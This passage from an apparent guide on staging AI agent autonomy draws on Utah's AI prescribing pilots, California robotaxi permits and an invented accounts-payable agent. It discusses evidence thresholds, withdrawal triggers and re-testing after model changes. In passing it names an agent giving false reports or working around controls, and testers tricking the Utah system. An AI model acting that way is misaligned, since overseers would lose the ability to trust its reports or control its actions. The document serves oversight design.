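| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole list | 1 | 250 |
| Each class of drug | 9 | 2,250 |
| Each drug | 192 | 48,000 |

By the zero-failure formula, 250 prescriptions without a mistake rule out failure rates above about 1.2%. Assessing each drug separately would provide that assurance for every drug, but rarely prescribed drugs might never reach 250 prescriptions. Grouping drugs by class is a reasonable compromise because a physician asks similar questions about similar drugs.

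They aren't perfect, though. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and it was in the same class as ordinary blood pressure pills. The state gives no reason for removing it, but a drug that differs this much from the rest of its class is a good candidate for an exception.

### What 91% agreement can justify

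In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

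The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The state requires at least 95% agreement before a newer pilot can advance. Doctronic would miss that threshold with the first figure and meet it with the 97%. A firm that sets a similar threshold should decide whose agreement counts before it sees any results.

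One reason to be generous is that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board. But the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system.

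The strongest objection, from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), was about what the unit includes. In April 2026 the board, which had learned about the pilot only after its launch, asked the state to suspend it. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as repetitive administrative work, but the board said a physician must reassess the patient each time, because a patient who keeps renewing without assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

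The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the AI had to conduct "a comprehensive medical assessment" each time. This answers the immediate safety worry but concedes much of the board's point, because work that needs a medical assessment isn't clerical. The label "renewing a prescription" makes the task sound smaller than it is, as "edits supplier records" did.

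Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch. Doctronic's only study tested a different unit, diagnosis. In 500 telehealth consultations, its AI reached the same diagnosis as a doctor about 80% of the time. Reviewing every renewal in the first phase partly makes up for the lack of refill data, provided the reviewers stay attentive.

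### A separate grant for acne

In October 2026 Utah let another company's AI, from Nolla Health, write new prescriptions. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes this as one of three pilots that could eventually provide care plans or medications without human review. The AI may diagnose milder acne in adults and choose from a short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

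Utah gave Nolla a separate agreement for new prescriptions rather than treating them as an extension of renewals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use the grant for anything outside its proposal, and all parties must sign any change.

Accounts of the supervision in Utah's AI prescribing pilot differ. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a physician approving every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviewing decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checking a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that two independent physicians approve each prescription at first, and that the last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10%. Before the pilot can leave the first stage, the office also requires hundreds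 of cases with at least 95% agreement and no patient treated whom the AI should have turned away.

The evidence requirement is better than a patient count alone, since a good record and a bad one can have the same count. It is also sensible to separate the two kinds of mistake, because physicians can reasonably disagree about which cream to try, but treating a patient the rules exclude is not tolerable.

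### Roads, weather and speeds

A driverless car does the same task everywhere, so regulators divide its autonomy almost entirely by the conditions it drives in. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as road type, area, speed, weather and time of day.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) authorizes self-driving cars, and the Public Utilities Commission authorizes companies to carry passengers in them. A company that wants to deploy its cars has to tell the DMV the cars' operational design domain and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it. Two permits from September 2021 had very different domains. Cruise could operate in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles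 per hour. Both could drive in rain and light fog.

Waymo has since widened its service in steps. In March 2025 it opened in part of Silicon Valley, and that November it began carrying public riders on freeways. The same month, the DMV approved a much larger area, including Sacramento and a stretch of southern California down to San Diego. In January 2026 Waymo began serving San Francisco's airport, initially only for selected riders.

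In March 2024, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to carry passengers on freeways, but the company first spent more than a year driving employees there. A manager can also leave some authority unused at first, by authorizing payments up to $1,000 but setting the software's limit at $750 for the first month.

Naming the condition that changes also makes problems easier to trace. If mistakes rise after a company allows its cars onto freeways, it can check freeway driving first. This works only for conditions the system can detect, and a car can detect that it is on a freeway far more reliably than an accounts agent can detect that a request is suspicious.

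### Signs that a unit is the wrong size

A unit is probably too coarse if its failures cluster in one part. Suppose foreign-currency invoices are 10% of the total but account for four of the agent's last five mistakes. If mistakes were equally likely on every invoice, the chance of four or more of the five falling in that group would be about 1 in 2,200 (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵). Even if the manager had looked at 20 groups of that size before noticing this one, the chance that any of them would look so bad is below 1%. She should test foreign-currency invoices separately before splitting the unit.

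Exceptions are another sign that a unit is too coarse. If staff keep adding notes such as "except for the Danish supplier", they have already split the unit informally, though it is still a single unit in the software. A unit is also too coarse if nobody dares to withdraw it because too much work would stop.

A unit is probably too fine if evidence never accumulates. If the firm sees *v* cases a month and the model changes every *L* months, the unit can't collect 299 live trials when

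*v* × *L* < 299

With a new model every six months, that rules out any unit with fewer than 50 cases a month. The manager can combine such a unit with similar work, test it on old cases, or leave it at assist. Two units that staff always use, test and promote together should probably be one.

Automatic approvals are more ambiguous. They may mean that the unit is too small to be worth a decision, that the agent is excellent, or that the clerk is inattentive. If the clerk catches every planted error and the agent makes no mistakes of its own, the manager should consider reducing supervision before she redraws any boundaries.

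Getting this wrong can have large consequences. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* cites an industry report on more than 10,000 developers that associated AI use with 98% more merged code changes but also 91% more review time. The paper concludes that review capacity, more than coding speed, often limits how much a team delivers.

The software team in its example protects that capacity by letting the agent update libraries on its own and requiring an approved plan only for riskier work, such as login changes. The two units overlap when the agent updates the library that handles logins. The stricter rule should then apply, and the team can enforce it with a list of libraries that always need a plan.

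Even if the agent installed 60 updates in a quarter without incident, its failure rate could still be almost 5%. The team could reasonably let it keep installing routine updates without approval and try slightly larger ones under review, but the team has learned nothing about how it handles login changes. The team's decision also relies on the test suite and vulnerability scanner, so if someone switches the scanner off, the updates should need approval again.

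### When to withdraw a unit

Utah requires companies to report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report pauses the AI's independent work, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The finance manager could return a unit to assist if any of these things happens:

- The agent causes a serious loss or comes close to causing one.
- Its rate of mistakes rises above a limit set in advance, as in the Digital Apprentice's demotion rule.
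- A check that the unit relies on stops working.
- The work changes, for example because the firm buys a company with foreign suppliers.
- The agent gives a false report or works around a control. In this case she should return every unit to assist.

California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver for several of these reasons. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The state's DMV found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension increased supervision without banning the cars, since Cruise could still test them with a driver on board.

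Returning a unit to assist doesn't correct what the agent has already done. If reviewers sampled one in 20 of the month's 900 typed invoices, nobody has looked at the other 855. The manager should have someone check the invoices processed since the unit was last known to be working, and cancel any doubtful payments that haven't gone out.

The manager also needs people who can take over the work when she withdraws a unit. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met so many dark traffic lights that their requests for confirmation from remote staff piled up. Some cars blocked intersections while they waited, and Waymo paused its service. An accounts department that suddenly has to approve 1,000 matches a month could have a similar backlog. Smaller units help because the manager can withdraw one without overloading her staff.

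### When unused authority should expire

Utah's agreements last up to 12 months. The state can extend them twice, but each time someone has to decide that the pilot should continue.

For the accounts agent, a unit's authorization could expire after six months, after three months without use, or when the model changes, whichever comes first. An unused authorization saves no work, but the agent can still use it by mistake or an attacker can exploit it. Expiry should also remove the software permission, since a permission left in place is just as dangerous after the authorization ends.

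Some work happens only once a year, such as sending suppliers their annual statements. Three months of disuse would always end the authorization for that work, and it should, because the model and the forms will probably be different a year later and a person should watch the first few cases. But the expiry dates have no effect if the manager renews 12 units with a single click every six months.

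### What evidence survives a new model or tool

Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, warns about "scope creep" in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at first.

Doctronic's pilot gives some reason for concern because the system may change after its performance is measured. Physicians judged that the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and one of the founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The tuned system would approve borderline cases that it used to pass to physicians, and its earlier agreement rate wouldn't cover those cases. The state seems aware of this, since it welcomed the AI's caution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce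 it. But Doctronic's proposal also promises to feed clinical outcomes back into training, while its phases are defined only by patient counts, so the 250th patient could be dealing with a different system from the first.

How much evidence survives depends on what it describes:

| Evidence | After a new model version | After a new tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task descriptions and limits in code | Survive | Check whether the tool gets around them |
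| Forbidden combinations | Survive | Tag the tool's effects and check again |
| Test cases with known answers | Survive | Survive, but add cases that use the tool |
| The agent's past results | Help choose what to test | Survive only for sessions without the tool |
| Tests of honest reporting | Repeat | Repeat where the agent can use the tool |

Where software can replay old cases overnight, the manager should test the new version and give it no credit for the old version's results. Partial credit would mean counting *n*₀ trials of the old version and *n*₁ trials of the new one as *n*₁ + *δn*₀ trials, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. But the old results contain no information about how similar the new version is, so *δ* is a guess. With 1,000 clean trials on the old version and *δ* = 0.3, the new version would start with credit for 300, enough to pass the 1% test before it had run a single trial.

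She can learn more by running both versions on the same cases. Suppose the new version corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes and makes 5 new ones. It is better overall, but if all 5 new mistakes are on part deliveries, it has become worse at that kind of work. If the vendor still offers the old version, it can keep working during the test while the new one drafts at shadow.

Autonomy also gradually reduces the supply of cases with known answers. When a clerk approved every match, each one became a test case. At the autonomous-sampled level, nobody checks 19 in 20 matches, so their records show only what the old version decided. Using them to grade the new version would reward it for repeating the old version's mistakes. The manager should keep a set of cases that people have checked and add to it every month.

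### The accounts grant, revised once

Six months after the finance manager made her grant, the vendor releases a new version of the model. All the numbers in this revision are invented.

She finds several things to investigate in her log. Staff found 14 mistakes in matching typed invoices, and 11 involved credit notes, which reduce an earlier bill and make up only 4% of the total. The agent always puts an invoice on hold when it asks for a missing order number, although the two actions are separate units. It has looked up a supplier online only once, in the first month.

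She tests the new version only on cases that a person has checked. For ordinary typed invoices, she uses those from her original test and those reviewers have sampled since. A clerk checks the 216 credit notes from the six months by hand, which takes about seven hours. She sets the pass marks before testing, so that a version with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing each test.

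| Unit | Supervision before | Result with the new version | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match typed invoices, except credit notes | Autonomous-sampled | 3 wrong in 1,000; up to 4 allowed | Keep |
| Match credit notes | Autonomous-sampled, as part of typed invoices | 9 wrong in 216 | Split off and return to assist |
| Match scanned invoices | Assist | 1 wrong in 473; 1 allowed | Widen to autonomous-sampled |
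| Schedule payments of $500 to $1,000 to known suppliers | Assist | None wrong in 360; none allowed | Widen to autonomous-sampled |
| Put an invoice on hold and ask for its order number | Autonomous-sampled, as two units | None wrong in 300; none allowed | Merge |
| Look up a supplier online | Autonomous-sampled | Not tested | Let it expire |
| Change a bank account | Shadow | Only 3 genuine requests in six months | Keep at shadow |

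Units not in the table, such as correcting addresses, also have to pass their own tests again. Until they do, the new version works on them at the assist level.

Raising the payment limit affects other controls. The firm makes about 60 payments a month in the new range, which adds about $2,000 a day to the $8,000 that the agent normally schedules. The new total of about $10,000 is within the daily limit of $12,000 but leaves less room for a busy day. The limit for a single invoice has to rise to $1,000. She leaves the limit for each supplier at $1,500 over 30 days, so a second $800 invoice from the same supplier in that period still goes to a clerk.

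Before the revision, her staff approved about 100 scanned invoices and 150 payments a month, or roughly 12 items a working day. Now they approve about 90 payments and 36 credit notes a month, or roughly six items a day. For the first month, she has them use some of the time saved to check one scanned invoice in five, because the new version has never matched a scanned invoice without a person approving it.
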